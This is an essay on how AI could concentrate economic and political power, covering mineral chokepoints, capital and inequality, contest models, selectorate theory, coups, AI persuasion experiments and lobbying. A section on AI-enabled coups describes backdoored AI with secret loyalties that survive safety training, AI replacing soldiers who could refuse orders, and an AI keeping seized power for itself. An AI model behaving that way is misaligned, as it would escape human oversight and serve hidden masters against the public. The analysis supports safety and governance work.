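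China has already used its power over the gallium supply. It began to require export licences in 2023 and banned exports to the United States in 2024, and the price outside China rose sharply. The United States has restricted exports of chip technology to China, and Korinek and Vipra describe how China responded with large state investments in its own chip industry, including a fund of $47.5 billion. Cutting off a rival holds it back for a time but also gives it a strong reason to build a replacement.

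A new mine usually takes a decade or more to go from discovery to production. Refineries don't depend on local ore as mines do, but anyone who builds one risks losing money if the dominant producer cuts its price. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan all stopped producing gallium when cheaper Chinese supplies arrived. According to Akimitsu, China has only 1.3 per cent of the world's cobalt reserves but refines 79 per cent of the world's supply, and it has 32 per cent of graphite reserves but processes 93 per cent of the graphite. Akimitsu points out that China's position in both minerals comes mainly from the refineries it has built, not its geology, so other governments could change it by paying for refineries of their own.

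A substitute doesn't always make buyers less dependent on a dominant supplier. Manufacturers can make graphite from petroleum coke instead of mining it, but this takes a lot of cheap electricity. China makes 91 to 94 per cent of the synthetic graphite used in batteries, so buyers who switched from natural graphite would depend on China just as much.

A company's control of a chokepoint can give power to the state where it operates, even if the state owns no shares in the company. ASML collects the income from its machines, but the Dutch government decides whether it may export them.

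### From wages to capital

Most people have little to sell except their work, and nobody can work more than 24 hours a day. Ownership of companies, land and machines has no such limit and is distributed much less equally than the capacity to work. If AI did the work instead, people without capital would lose their main source of income and bargaining power, even if thousands of companies still competed with each other.

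Imagine an economy of 100 people in which wages make up 60 per cent of all income and everyone earns the same wage. The other 40 per cent goes to owners of capital, and one person owns half of the capital. She gets 20.6 per cent of all income. If machines take over all the work and ownership doesn't change, she gets 50 per cent. If total income also grows tenfold, the other 99 people have on average about six times their previous income, but their combined share falls from 79.4 to 50 per cent. Growth could end poverty in such an economy and still leave one person with far more influence than anyone else.

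Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, argue that ownership would become still more unequal over time. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 claim that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was probably wrong about the past, because capital and labour used to need each other. When the rich bought more hammers than workers could use, the extra hammers were worth little and wages rose. If machines could do all the work by themselves, investors could keep adding them without running short of workers.

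Even small differences in saving then grow into large differences in wealth. Suppose two families both earn 10 per cent a year on their wealth and live only on that income. One reinvests half of it and the other a tenth, so their fortunes grow by 5 and 1 per cent a year. If they start with equal wealth, the first is seven times as rich as the second after 50 years. In Patel's summary of the essay, the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors end up "controlling all the galaxies".

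In Forethought's interview *Will automation cause runaway inequality*, Trammell says the "privatisation of returns" is already concentrating wealth. For example, investors valued OpenAI at $157 billion in October 2024, when ordinary savers couldn't buy its shares on a stock exchange. If the most profitable companies stay private while they grow, wealthy, well-connected people can earn more from each dollar than people with a pension fund.

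Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) disputes the essay's claims that workers' share of income will fall to zero and that a worldwide progressive tax on capital is then essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. It argues that the debate mixes up several separate questions, including how easily machines can replace workers, how fast equipment wears out and who really pays a tax.

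Wear is especially important for AI. A chip that costs $100, earns $30 a year and is worthless after four years brings in $120, but $100 of that only recovers the chip's price, so its owner gains $20. A family can keep the same farmland for centuries, but it would have to replace chips every few years and choose well each time. Capital's share of income before subtracting wear can therefore rise much faster than the income its owners can keep.

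The claim about workers is strongest in the long run. In Jones's models, people continue to earn a large share of income as long as some essential work needs them, but in Restrepo's, nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of computers. People may also want some things because a human made them. Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* gives a similar reason for optimism about human creators, but says this may be wishful thinking. However, a later episode of Patel's podcast, with Trammell and the economist Alex Imas, raises the point that human employees would be hard to fit into an economy of machines. A firm might refuse to hire a capable person because the machines in the process work a hundred times faster.

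A tax could spread the income from capital more widely, but owners have a reason to move their capital out of any country that taxes it heavily, and they can spend money opposing the tax. Governments would have to act together, and do so before owners gained enough influence to stop them.

When capital receives a larger share of income, owners as a group gain power. Whether any one owner gains power depends on how ownership and control are distributed. Millions of people can own shares in a company through their pension funds without having any say in how it uses its AI. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta with less than a fifth of its shares. Distributing the income from AI more widely would therefore not necessarily distribute control over what the AI does.

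### How often the lead changes

So far, no AI developer has turned an early lead into lasting control of the market. When Korinek and Vipra wrote the first version of their paper in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. At the end of 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft, which used OpenAI's models, together took 69 per cent of spending on generative AI. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that scored higher than the original GPT-4. One of them, xAI, reached the top three within 17 months of its founding.

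The lead has kept changing since then. It changed 17 times on the Epoch Capabilities Index between February 2024 and June 2026, or about once every seven weeks. In July 2026, no developer had more than 19 per cent of the activity on OpenRouter. This isn't directly comparable with the 69 per cent for 2023, which measured spending across the whole market, but it fits the same pattern. Moggi expects scaling to produce lasting gaps between companies, which describes chip manufacturing much better than AI model developers.

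Open models, which anyone can download and run, have been about four months behind the best closed ones. This limits how much the leading developer can charge. Customers can use an open model about as good as the best closed model of four months earlier for little more than the cost of running it, so they will pay extra only for what the newest model does better.

Frequent changes at the top don't rule out concentration later. Korinek and Vipra compare AI with the digital platform market of the early 2000s, where companies competed fiercely for years and often lost a lot of money. Most gave up when the losses became too large, and the few that survived began to earn monopoly profits. Companies now losing money on AI may be hoping for the same outcome.

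The lead can change hands without power moving to someone new. OpenAI repeatedly released a better model soon after losing first place, so the same few companies can pass the lead back and forth for years. The United States and China are even harder to displace. In 2025, Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 leading models in Akimitsu's data, American organisations released 68, and the rest of the world released 17.

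The index also covers only models that Epoch AI can test, so a developer that kept its best model for its own research could be further ahead than it appears. The faster AI improves, the larger the gap in capability that a four-month lead creates. A developer four months ahead would be about 26 per cent more capable than its follower if capability doubled every year, and twice as capable if it doubled every four months.

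## Where returns come from in political competition

A candidate who gets slightly fewer votes than her rival usually gets no office, whereas a company with a slightly worse product can still sell to some customers. In politics, people can also take things by force. The value of a lead in a violent struggle depends on how reliably the stronger side wins, and on how many people have to obey the winner for victory to be worth anything.

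### How much a lead is worth

In 1980 the economist Gordon Tullock proposed a formula for contests such as lobbying, in which rivals spend money or effort on a prize. If one side puts in $x$ and the other $y$, the first side's chance of winning is

$$\frac{x^m}{x^m + y^m}$$

The exponent $m$ is the decisiveness of the contest. The higher it is, the more an advantage in effort or strength raises the chance of winning.

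| Lead | Chance of winning at m = 1 | m = 3 | m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 to 1 | 52% | 57% | 72% |
| 2 to 1 | 67% | 89% | 99.9% |
| 10 to 1 | 91% | 99.9% | almost 100% |

At a decisiveness of 1, a side twice as strong as its opponent still loses a third of the time. At 10, it loses about once in a thousand contests, so a modest lead is enough to win almost every time. In the earlier worked example, the ceiling of 2 kept the AI leader just under twice as strong as its rival. At a decisiveness of 10, that ceiling would hardly protect the rival.

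Hirshleifer (1989) points out in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* that the formula can also describe how rivals divide a prize. In elections, the rules largely set the decisiveness, $m$. Under proportional representation, $m$ is about 1, and a party's share of the seats matches its share of the votes. British elections in the first half of the twentieth century roughly followed a "cube law", with an $m$ of 3. A party with 55 per cent of the two main parties' combined vote won about 65 per cent of their combined seats.

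Sometimes one side has a built-in advantage, as defenders often do. *Economics of Conflict* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2006) reviews a version of the formula that allows for this. Suppose a government would beat an equally strong challenger two times out of three. If $m$ is 1, the challenger needs twice the government's strength for an even chance. If $m$ is 3, it needs only 1.26 times the government's strength, so holding office protects a government less when the contest is decisive. Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no attempt to estimate such formulas from data on real conflicts, and any figure for a future struggle over AI would be a guess.

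Tullock's formula depends only on the ratio between the two sides. Hirshleifer proposed an alternative in which the difference matters:

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(x-y)}}$$

Here $k$ is the decisiveness parameter. With $k = 0.04$, a side with 200 units of strength against 100 wins 98 per cent of the time. If a shortage halves both sides' strength, to 100 and 50, the leader's chance falls to 88 per cent. In Tullock's formula it wouldn't change, because the ratio stays the same. So a shortage that leaves the ratio unchanged may still help the weaker side, if the difference formula is closer to the truth. Hirshleifer expected the ratio to matter on an open battlefield where everyone is well informed, and the difference to matter where the weaker side has places to hide, information is poor or the winner gets tired. Many political struggles are of the second kind. For example, a party that loses an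 election badly still has its members, its donors and some friendly newspapers.

### Why the weaker side often gains ground

The formulas treat each side's effort as fixed, but people choose what share of their resources to put into a fight. Hirshleifer (1991) argued in *The Paradox of Power* that poorer or smaller combatants often improve their position relative to richer ones, because they have good reason to fight harder. He thought this helped explain why governments redistribute income from the rich to the poor.

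In a model that Garfinkel and Skaperdas present, two sides each divide their resources between weapons and useful work. Everything they produce goes into a common pot, which they either fight over or divide according to their chances of winning. Suppose the richer side has 140 units, the poorer side has 60, and $m$ is 1. Moving one unit from work to weapons shrinks the pot by the same amount whichever side does it, so both sides put 50 units into weapons. That is 36 per cent of the richer side's resources and 83 per cent of the poorer side's. The remaining 100 units produce 100 units of goods, and each side can expect to get 50, even though the richer side started with more than twice the resources.

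The result changes as the contest becomes more decisive. If $m$ is 3, the poorer side puts everything into weapons and still has fewer than the richer side. The richer side gets 64 per cent of the income, less than its 70 per cent share of the original resources. At an $m$ of about 4, its share of the income roughly matches its share of the resources, and at 10 it gets 89 per cent. This agrees with Hirshleifer's conclusion that the richer side improves its relative position only when conflict is decisive enough.

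A very large gap in resources also weakens the paradox. If $m$ is 1, the poorer side can match the richer side's weapons only if the richer side has less than three times its resources. If $m$ is 3, the limit is five-thirds. But even beyond the limit, the poorer side may get a larger share of the income than its share of the resources. If $m$ is 1 and the richer side has 180 units to the poorer side's 20, the richer side has 90 per cent of the resources but gets only 68 per cent of the income.

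Being good at useful work can even be a disadvantage. Suppose both sides have 100 units, but one produces four times as many goods with each unit of work. That side gives up four times as many goods for every unit it moves into weapons, so it arms less, and at an $m$ of 1 its chance of winning is only a third. So an AI that only helped a company produce more could leave it rich but poorly defended. If the AI also made the company four times as good at producing weapons, the company's chance of winning would rise to 55 per cent. Whether economic power leads to political power therefore depends on whether AI is useful for fighting as well as for making things.

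*Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?* (Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith, 1998) tested the paradox in 24 laboratory experiments with 279 people and found support for it. However, the model assumes that everything the two sides produce can be taken by either side, and a rich side whose property is secure has much less to fear. The weaker side's extra effort has also consisted largely of people's time and willingness to take risks. If machines did most of the fighting, determination would matter less, and a side that was short of machines might have nothing else to contribute.

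### How many supporters a ruler needs

Treating each side as a single actor leaves out the fact that its members may desert. In *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith and colleagues ask how many of them a ruler needs. In their terms, the *selectorate* is everyone with some say in choosing the ruler, and the *winning coalition* is the people whose support keeps the ruler in office. In a one-party state, the selectorate might be several million party members, and the winning coalition a few hundred generals and officials.

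Suppose a ruler has $100 million a year for rewarding supporters and needs 100 of them, out of 10,000 people who could fill the role. A challenger with the same money could pay each supporter $1 million a year. But a supporter who helps the challenger to power has perhaps a 1 per cent chance of a place in the new coalition, since the challenger can choose from all 10,000 people. Deserting is therefore worth about $10,000 a year on average. The ruler can keep all 100 supporters loyal by paying each slightly more than that, about $1 million in total, which leaves about $99 million.

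A ruler who needs 5,000 of the 10,000 is in a much weaker position. A challenger could pay each supporter only $20,000, but a deserter now has an even chance of a place in the challenger's coalition, so deserting is again worth $10,000. The ruler must match that for all 5,000 supporters, which costs $50 million. With so many supporters, it is often cheaper to build roads and schools that everyone can use than to pay each person. In the full theory, a challenger can also promise a large one-off reward, which makes loyalty more expensive, but a ruler with a small coalition still keeps more. Anything that reduces the number of supporters a ruler needs therefore makes office more valuable to the ruler.

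The evidence for the theory is disputed. Nobody can observe the size of a winning coalition directly, so Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors infer it from features such as competitive elections. In 2008 Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone argued that most of the book's statistical results disappear once the analysis properly controls for democracy. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors replied with new tests, which they thought confirmed the theory's main claims.

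Rewarding supporters can also produce increasing returns. *Ruling the Roost* analyses a game in which candidates can promise eggs to voters, so those who already own many chickens have an advantage. If all players simply want as many eggs as possible, one player ends up with all the chickens and eggs. This spiral doesn't occur when the rules forbid promising eggs. The ban works much like the barriers Walzer wanted between money and political office.

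### Coups and what soldiers expect

A ruler's supporters also watch one another. The political scientist Naunihal Singh interviewed people involved in coups in Ghana, and he argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that a coup is more like a coordination problem than a battle. Most soldiers don't want to shoot at other soldiers or end up on the losing side, so each tries to guess what the rest will do.

Whether a coup succeeds can depend on whether soldiers expect it to. Suppose each of ten regiments will join a coup only if it expects at least five others to join. With the same weapons and grievances, all ten will join if they expect the coup to succeed, and none will if they expect it to fail. Plotters therefore try to seize the radio or television station early and announce that they have already won. Generals have an advantage over junior officers because they can call meetings, give orders and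 make their victory look certain.

The men who tried to take over the Soviet Union in August 1991 included the defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB, so on paper they commanded nearly all the country's armed force. But they looked nervous at their press conference, and that evening state television showed Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, opposing them from on top of a tank. Army officers hesitated or changed sides, and the coup collapsed within three days. In a contest like this, the lead that matters is in expected support. A slight change in what people expect may settle the outcome, and having more tanks helps only if it changes those expectations.

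### Why consent was hard to replace

In a 1741 essay, the philosopher David Hume wondered why a few people can so easily govern many. He argued that rulers have only opinion to support them, because the governed are always stronger. A sultan of Egypt might use his soldiers, the mamelukes, to force his subjects to obey, but he had to lead the soldiers themselves by their opinion.

Money can buy some of this support. But a soldier who serves for pay has to consider whether the ruler will still be in power to pay him next month, so bought loyalty is weakest when the ruler most needs it. The ruler can use informers to watch the soldiers, but then someone has to watch the informers. People who accept a ruler's authority obey without a separate payment or a guard for each of them, which is why authority is so valuable and why Patel treats it as the main source of power.

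On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against the East German government. The state still had its weapons and one of the most thorough surveillance systems in history, but the police and soldiers waiting in the city didn't open fire. A month later, the Berlin Wall fell.

Soldiers' refusal to obey doesn't always stop a government from using force. In May 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Tiananmen Square in Beijing. The leadership removed him, and the army cleared the square on the night of 3 June, killing at least several hundred people in the city. A government needs only enough willing soldiers to carry out the order and deter the rest from resisting. The Chinese leaders still depended on thousands of people to do this.

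### Replacing the people who could refuse

Even dictators now rely on others to keep them in power, as Forethought's summary of *AI-Enabled Coups* notes, but AI might end this dependence. The full report (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar 2025) argues that sufficiently advanced AI could do the work of these people. Hume's sultan would then no longer need his mamelukes. The report concentrates on AI that is better than the best human experts at skills that matter for seizing power, such as designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. It argues that such AI would make a coup possible even in an established democracy, and that the people most likely to attempt one are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects.

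The head of an institution could replace its staff with AI systems loyal only to that person. Human soldiers can mutiny if given an unlawful order. *AI-enabled power grabs*, a problem profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, warns that military AI could lack this check if its designers made it follow orders without scruple. In terms of selectorate theory, the winning coalition might shrink from several hundred people to a handful. Machines under a single command also wouldn't need to guess what the others would do, so the outcome of a coup would depend more on which side was stronger.

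Another risk is secret loyalty. An AI might appear to serve a government or its customers while serving somebody else, such as an executive of the company that built it. If many institutions used the same AI, that executive could have a loyal AI inside each of them. 80,000 Hours cites research in which Anthropic trained models to behave normally until they encountered a trigger. The hidden behaviour could survive standard safety training, which suggests that secret loyalties may be possible. Anthropic wasn't testing loyalty to a person, though, and hiding a reaction to one trigger is much easier than pursuing somebody's interests for years without anyone noticing.

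A small group might also keep the most powerful AI for itself. Davidson and colleagues suggest that senior people in an AI project or a government could have exclusive access to superhuman planning, persuasion, weapons design and hacking, and gradually use these capabilities to gain power until they were ready for a coup. They would need a lead that was large enough, given how decisive the contest was, and that lasted long enough to use, but they wouldn't need to replace an army.

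A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* objects that anyone who attempts such a coup has to trust the AI to hand over the power it seizes. The plotter can't easily use people to control the AI, since the plan depends on doing without them. If the AI has aims of its own, it could keep the power for itself. That risk is a good reason for a cautious general not to try, but everyone else would lose power whether the general or the AI ended up with it.

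A more practical objection is that a plotter would still need some people. Until robots can do all of the work, somebody has to repair the drones, run the power stations and replace failed chips. This might take only a few hundred technicians, but those with rare skills are hard to replace, so they could refuse to help or, according to selectorate theory, demand a great deal for their support.

The plotter would also have to get the machines into place while the old institutions still worked. Officers and officials have good reason to oppose an AI that takes orders only from the president. They may find it harder to resist a series of small changes, each with a sensible justification, such as keeping up with a foreign army. The remaining soldiers would realise too late that their refusal no longer mattered.

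AI doesn't have to be more obedient than people. An AI trained to reject unlawful orders might be a more reliable check than the soldiers in Beijing were. 80,000 Hours recommends such safeguards, along with several independent authorisations for extreme actions. Davidson and colleagues want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. If three suppliers' systems each controlled a third of a country's forces, a plotter would have to win over all three and would face something like the old coordination problem. But these safeguards depend on the people who can retrain or replace the AI, so whoever controls the training must also be subject to some check.

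No army yet relies mainly on AI to carry out its orders, so the argument remains a forecast. It can't be tested on past coups because they all needed people.

### Persuading people instead of replacing them

A plotter or politician who needs people may still be able to persuade them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing AI with human persuaders, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told participants whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

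| Persuaders | Number | Preparation | Shift in opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | The tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | About 8 more hours, with the AI that beat them | 9.7 | 4.1 |
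| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |

AI shifted opinions by about 13 points. Its lead over the coached debaters comes from one experiment, in which AI did slightly better. The debaters included four world champions, and the best performers could win £1,000. Even so, none of the 275 people in the first two experiments was reliably more persuasive than the AI.

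The AI's advantage seems to come from quantity. It replied almost instantly with about 294 words, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it did no better than coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims tended to be more persuasive, and false claims worked about as well as true ones.

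In the fourth experiment, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, professional fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and AI raised it by 21.3 pence. This is only weak evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion, because they meant persuading people to act against their own interests, and giving away a few pence does very little harm to a person's interests.

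AI's effect had mostly faded when Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 participants from the first three experiments again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. Among these participants, it had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. The researchers also detected no effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the fourth experiment. A short-lived effect can still help a campaign that reaches people in the week before an election, but a ruler who wants loyal supporters needs it to last.

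Agreeing with a policy also doesn't mean supporting a politician, much less obeying a dangerous order. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, and the experiments didn't measure votes. A soldier deciding whether to join a coup cares about what his comrades will do, and he may trust a friend's word over a stranger's, however many facts the stranger offers.

Voters' time would limit a campaign too. Talking to a million people for 14 minutes each takes about 233,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly 145 full-time canvassers. AI could hold all these conversations in a day, but only if a million people were willing to have them. A campaign that already has a large audience, or the money to reach one, would get more out of the same AI than a campaign without either.

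The experiments used models from four developers, so rival campaigns could all buy persuasive AI, and much of its effect might cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that cheap persuasion could even help small charities and local activists compete with richer opponents. They also note that the companies that build the models can decide which positions the models can be used to promote. If most campaigns came to depend on two or three such companies, a company could help one side by blocking the other from using its model to produce arguments.

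## How wealth, office and AI capability reinforce one another

A company that helps a candidate win may get contracts or favourable laws from the new government. If these make the company richer, it can help more candidates at the next election. An AI developer could also spend the money on chips and sell the government better AI, so that AI capability, wealth and office each help it gain more of the others. But this loop can die out if too much is lost each time one resource is converted into another. It can also make everyone involved more powerful without changing anyone's share of power.

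### Who ran New Haven

In *The Power Elite* (1956), the sociologist C. Wright Mills argued that a small group at the top of the US government, the largest corporations and the armed forces made the country's most important decisions. Many of its members came from well-known families, had attended the same schools and universities, and belonged to the same clubs. Mills didn't think they were conspiring, and thought some hardly realised they belonged to an elite. If he was right, a high position in one field usually gives access to the others, even if the three are formally separate.

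The political scientist Robert Dahl criticised Mills's methods and then closely studied one city, New Haven, Connecticut, in *Who Governs?* (1961). The city's 50 largest property owners, most of them companies, held nearly a third of the value of its real estate. Dahl asked whether such inequalities were "cumulative", meaning that people who had more of one resource also had more of the others.

Before about 1840, a few old families in New Haven combined wealth, education and social standing with the leading positions in religion, business and city government. Then industrialists grew rich without gaining the old families' standing. Later, politicians from immigrant families won office because voters liked them, and used their positions to hand out city jobs and influence decisions. Dahl concluded that by the 1950s resources were still very unequal, but different people had the most of each.

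Dahl traced decisions on party nominations, schools and urban renewal, and found that business leaders had little direct influence on most of them. They took more part in urban renewal, a federal programme that helped cities buy and clear land they considered slums and resell it to developers. But even there the mayor, Richard Lee, took the initiative, and he had to bargain constantly with businesses, developers, federal officials and voters.

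One person could still gain more power than anyone else. Under Mayor Lee, the city had what Dahl called an "executive-centered" coalition, in which the other leaders depended on Lee more than he depended on any of them. He achieved this by combining office, popularity and skill at bargaining, so the city is a small-scale example of concentration without a dominant resource. Dahl also thought such coalitions could break up quickly once their leader could no longer reconcile the members' aims.

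The sociologist G. William Domhoff later re-examined Dahl's interviews and consulted archives that Dahl hadn't used. Dahl had compared a list of 238 leading businesspeople and property owners with a list of 231 families who had attended the city's debutante ball, and found only 24 people on both. In *Who Really Ruled in Dahl's New Haven?*, Domhoff used membership of three social clubs instead of attendance at the ball, and looked at which companies shared directors. Of the largest bank's 25 directors, 24 belonged to at least one of the clubs, as did 56 per cent of the 319 local directors and law partners in the wider business network.

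Dahl's figures show more overlap than he suggested. New Haven had about 160,000 people, so two lists as long as his, drawn at random, would share less than one name on average. The 24 shared names are far more than that, although nine-tenths of the economic leaders weren't on the social list. Dahl and Domhoff disagree partly about whether to compare the overlap with what chance would produce or with what a single ruling class would produce.

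Overlap doesn't show that anyone used one resource to get another, since people can inherit both. The history of urban renewal is better evidence of conversion. By 1972 New Haven had received $1,018 in grants per inhabitant, compared with $453 in Newark and $409 in Boston. Dahl gave the credit to Lee and his staff. Domhoff gives most of it to Yale, because one of its trustees, Senator Prescott Bush, sat on the Senate's urban renewal committee. Domhoff also argues that local businesses supported the programme earlier and more strongly than Dahl realised. An article on the history website Bunk disputes this, arguing that New Haven's businesses gave much less support than Pittsburgh's. It describes Lee and his development chief taking two planeloads of New Haven's leaders to Pittsburgh in 1957 to see what could be done.

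Domhoff has a stronger objection to Dahl's findings on schools. Dahl counted who took part in decisions on matters such as eye tests and libraries, and found no business leaders. But businesspeople made up most of the Board of Finance, which prepared the budget. The city's elected aldermen could cut the board's spending estimates but not raise them. Business leaders could therefore keep school spending down without taking part in any of the decisions Dahl studied. The mayor appointed the board, however, so its business members had this power only as long as he wanted them there.

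Even in Domhoff's account, the business leaders couldn't carry out urban renewal by themselves. They failed to bring the city's landowners and shopkeepers together, so Lee's team did much of the coordinating. Yale's link to a senator may have helped the city more than Yale's money did. This fits the several-sources thesis, because the wealthy got results mainly through people in office. But the wealthy and the officeholders both benefited. Yale and the businesses got land, while Lee got publicity and hopes of higher office. Many of the residents who lost their homes had few resources besides their votes.

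### How much policy money buys

In 1972 Gordon Tullock, the economist who devised the contest formula, asked why companies spend so little on politics when government decisions are worth so much to them. If a dollar in donations reliably brought in $100 in subsidies, companies would keep donating until the return fell.

Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2003), in *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?*, argue that donors mostly aren't buying policy. Campaign contributions had not grown noticeably as a share of GDP in over a century, and had probably shrunk. Only about one in four earlier studies supported the claim that contributions buy legislators' votes. They found little relationship between money and votes after allowing for differences between legislators and between their constituents. Those differences matter because an oil company may donate to a Texas senator who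 would have voted for more drilling anyway, and someone who simply compared donations with votes would credit the donation. People also give more to campaigns as their incomes rise, just as they spend more on other things they enjoy.

In a 2016 paper on lobbying by the US energy industry, the economist Karam Kang estimated how much companies' spending changed the chance that Congress would pass each bill. The effect was very small, but the average return on the spending was still more than 130 per cent.

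Lobbying can bring a high return even when it barely changes a law's chance of passing, because laws can be worth so much. Suppose a company spends $1 million lobbying for a law that would earn it $2.3 billion. If this raises the chance of the law passing by a tenth of a percentage point, the company gains $2.3 million on average, a return of 130 per cent. But such lobbying would change the result only about once in a thousand attempts, so studies that look for bought votes could miss most of what makes lobbying profitable.

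The average return on lobbying doesn't show what the next million dollars would earn. A company may spend its first million getting its arguments in front of the right committee and its tenth only repeating them. If returns fall this quickly, lobbying makes a company somewhat richer but doesn't give it control of a government. Kang's estimate also covers only one industry and one two-year Congress.

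AI companies and their investors have begun to spend heavily on elections. In August 2025, backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched a super PAC called Leading the Future with more than $100 million in commitments. A super PAC can spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future opposes having AI laws that differ from state to state. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want stronger AI safeguards.

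A hundred million dollars is a lot of money in congressional races, but it is less than a thousandth of OpenAI's valuation in October 2024, so the industry could spend far more if it expected a good return. The two groups want different things, so some of their spending cancels out. Even so, candidates may come to give more weight to what AI companies want, and less to people who can't fund a campaign.

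### From market power to political power and back

In *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm*, Zingales (2017) argues that spending is a poor measure of a company's influence. In 2014 Google spent $16 million on lobbying, or 0.02 per cent of its revenue. He points out that nobody would measure the Mafia's power by the bribes it pays, because people obey it out of fear. Companies don't threaten violence, but an official who opposes a large employer may worry about finding a good job later.

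A threat carried out against one person can also influence others. In 2024, a super PAC funded by cryptocurrency companies spent about $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who lost his seat. He might have lost anyway, since Ohio voted heavily for Trump, but other politicians could still take his defeat as a warning.

Zingales argues that market power makes a company more able and more eager to influence politics. A company that will clearly still be rich in ten years can credibly promise an official a future job, while a company with many competitors can't promise much, and some of those competitors will lobby for opposing policies. A monopoly also has more to lose from a hostile government. If political influence helps it keep competitors out, it becomes richer and can gain more influence. Zingales calls this a "Medici vicious circle", after the banking family that came to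 rule Florence.

For more than two centuries, the East India Company used its wealth to secure legal privileges that made it wealthier. In 1600 it received a 15-year monopoly on English trade with the East. When Parliament chartered a rival, some of the company's shareholders bought enough of the rival's shares to force a merger. The company then lent the British Treasury £3.2 million in return for a renewed monopoly. By 1764 it also effectively ruled Bengal, where it could tax land and control the grain trade. Through further lobbying and bribes, it kept its tea monopoly until 1833.

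Zingales has to rely more on individual cases for the modern United States. In 1998 Citigroup's predecessor merged with an insurance company, although the law didn't allow banks to own insurers. The Treasury secretary, Robert Rubin, helped persuade his fellow Democrats to change the law, and Citigroup hired him in October 1999, three months after he left office, at $15 million a year. Rubin may have supported the change on its merits rather than in the hope of a job. Zingales also cites a study that found regulators were about 45 per cent less likely to take action against banks that lobbied. This suggests that lobbying protects banks, but banks that lobby may differ from others in ways that are hard to measure.

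In two of Zingales's other examples, political influence apparently protected the companies only temporarily. The US Federal Trade Commission dropped its case against Google, but the Justice Department sued the company in 2020, and in 2024 a judge ruled that it had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. Congress used to extend copyright whenever Disney was about to lose its rights to Mickey Mouse, but it let the copyright on the first Mickey Mouse films expire in January 2024. Temporary protection could still be enough for an AI developer that expects to be far stronger in three years.

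Zingales expects the loop to be weaker where newspapers, courts and prosecutors are independent of business, where the law limits donations, and where voters distrust large companies. The United States partly broke an earlier loop in this way over about four decades. In 1907 Congress banned companies from donating directly to candidates for federal office, and in 1914 it strengthened antitrust law. In the 1930s and 1940s, the government broke up large financial and electricity companies and enforced antitrust law more aggressively. Voters can also ignore business leaders, as they did in 2016 when they elected Donald Trump, whom none of the 100 largest American companies had endorsed.

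A loop can also start with political office. In the Soviet Union, the people who controlled the state took over nearly all economic resources, and in many other countries a ruler's friends get the best contracts. Zingales doesn't want companies to be powerless either, because a state without organised opposition can take what it likes.

AI capability could add new links to these loops. A government that relies on one developer's AI for defence or tax collection has a reason to keep that developer in business, even if it makes no political donations. Officials can speed up permits for data centres and power stations, or decide which foreign buyers can get the best chips. These favours would help a developer more than most subsidies would, because they would ease the shortages that limit its growth.

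### Several weak loops together

Most of these links look too weak to produce runaway growth alone, but economists who study AI research have worked out when several weak loops can produce it together.

Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) begins with a single feedback loop on a farm. If the farm doubles its workers and produces twice as much food, it can support twice as many new workers as before, so the number of workers grows at a steady percentage rate. If output more than doubles, growth speeds up. World population growth seems to have sped up in this way for centuries, because more people also meant more inventors. The population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, but 40 years to double from 3.2 billion. Growth has slowed since then, partly because richer families have fewer children. So a loop can weaken because people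 stop reinvesting their gains, even if no resource has run out.

Forethought defines *r* as the number of times output doubles for each doubling of input. Growth accelerates if *r* is above 1. The note covers three ways AI could improve AI and gives rough odds that each would accelerate.

| What AI improves | Chance that progress accelerates |
|---|---|
| Software | 50% |
| Chip designs and chipmaking technology | 65% |
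| Number of chips, by building factories with robots | 80% |
| Software and chip technology together | 75% |
| All three together | 90% |

These odds are informal judgements that leave out regulation and other human obstacles. The odds rise when loops combine because Forethought adds their *r* values. Two loops with an *r* of 0.6 each would slow down separately, but their combined *r* of 1.2 would make them accelerate.

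Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, derive a more general condition for a whole network of technologies. It is easiest to understand with two, such as software and chips. Let $A_1$ and $A_2$ be how advanced they are, and $g_1$ and $g_2$ how fast they improve:

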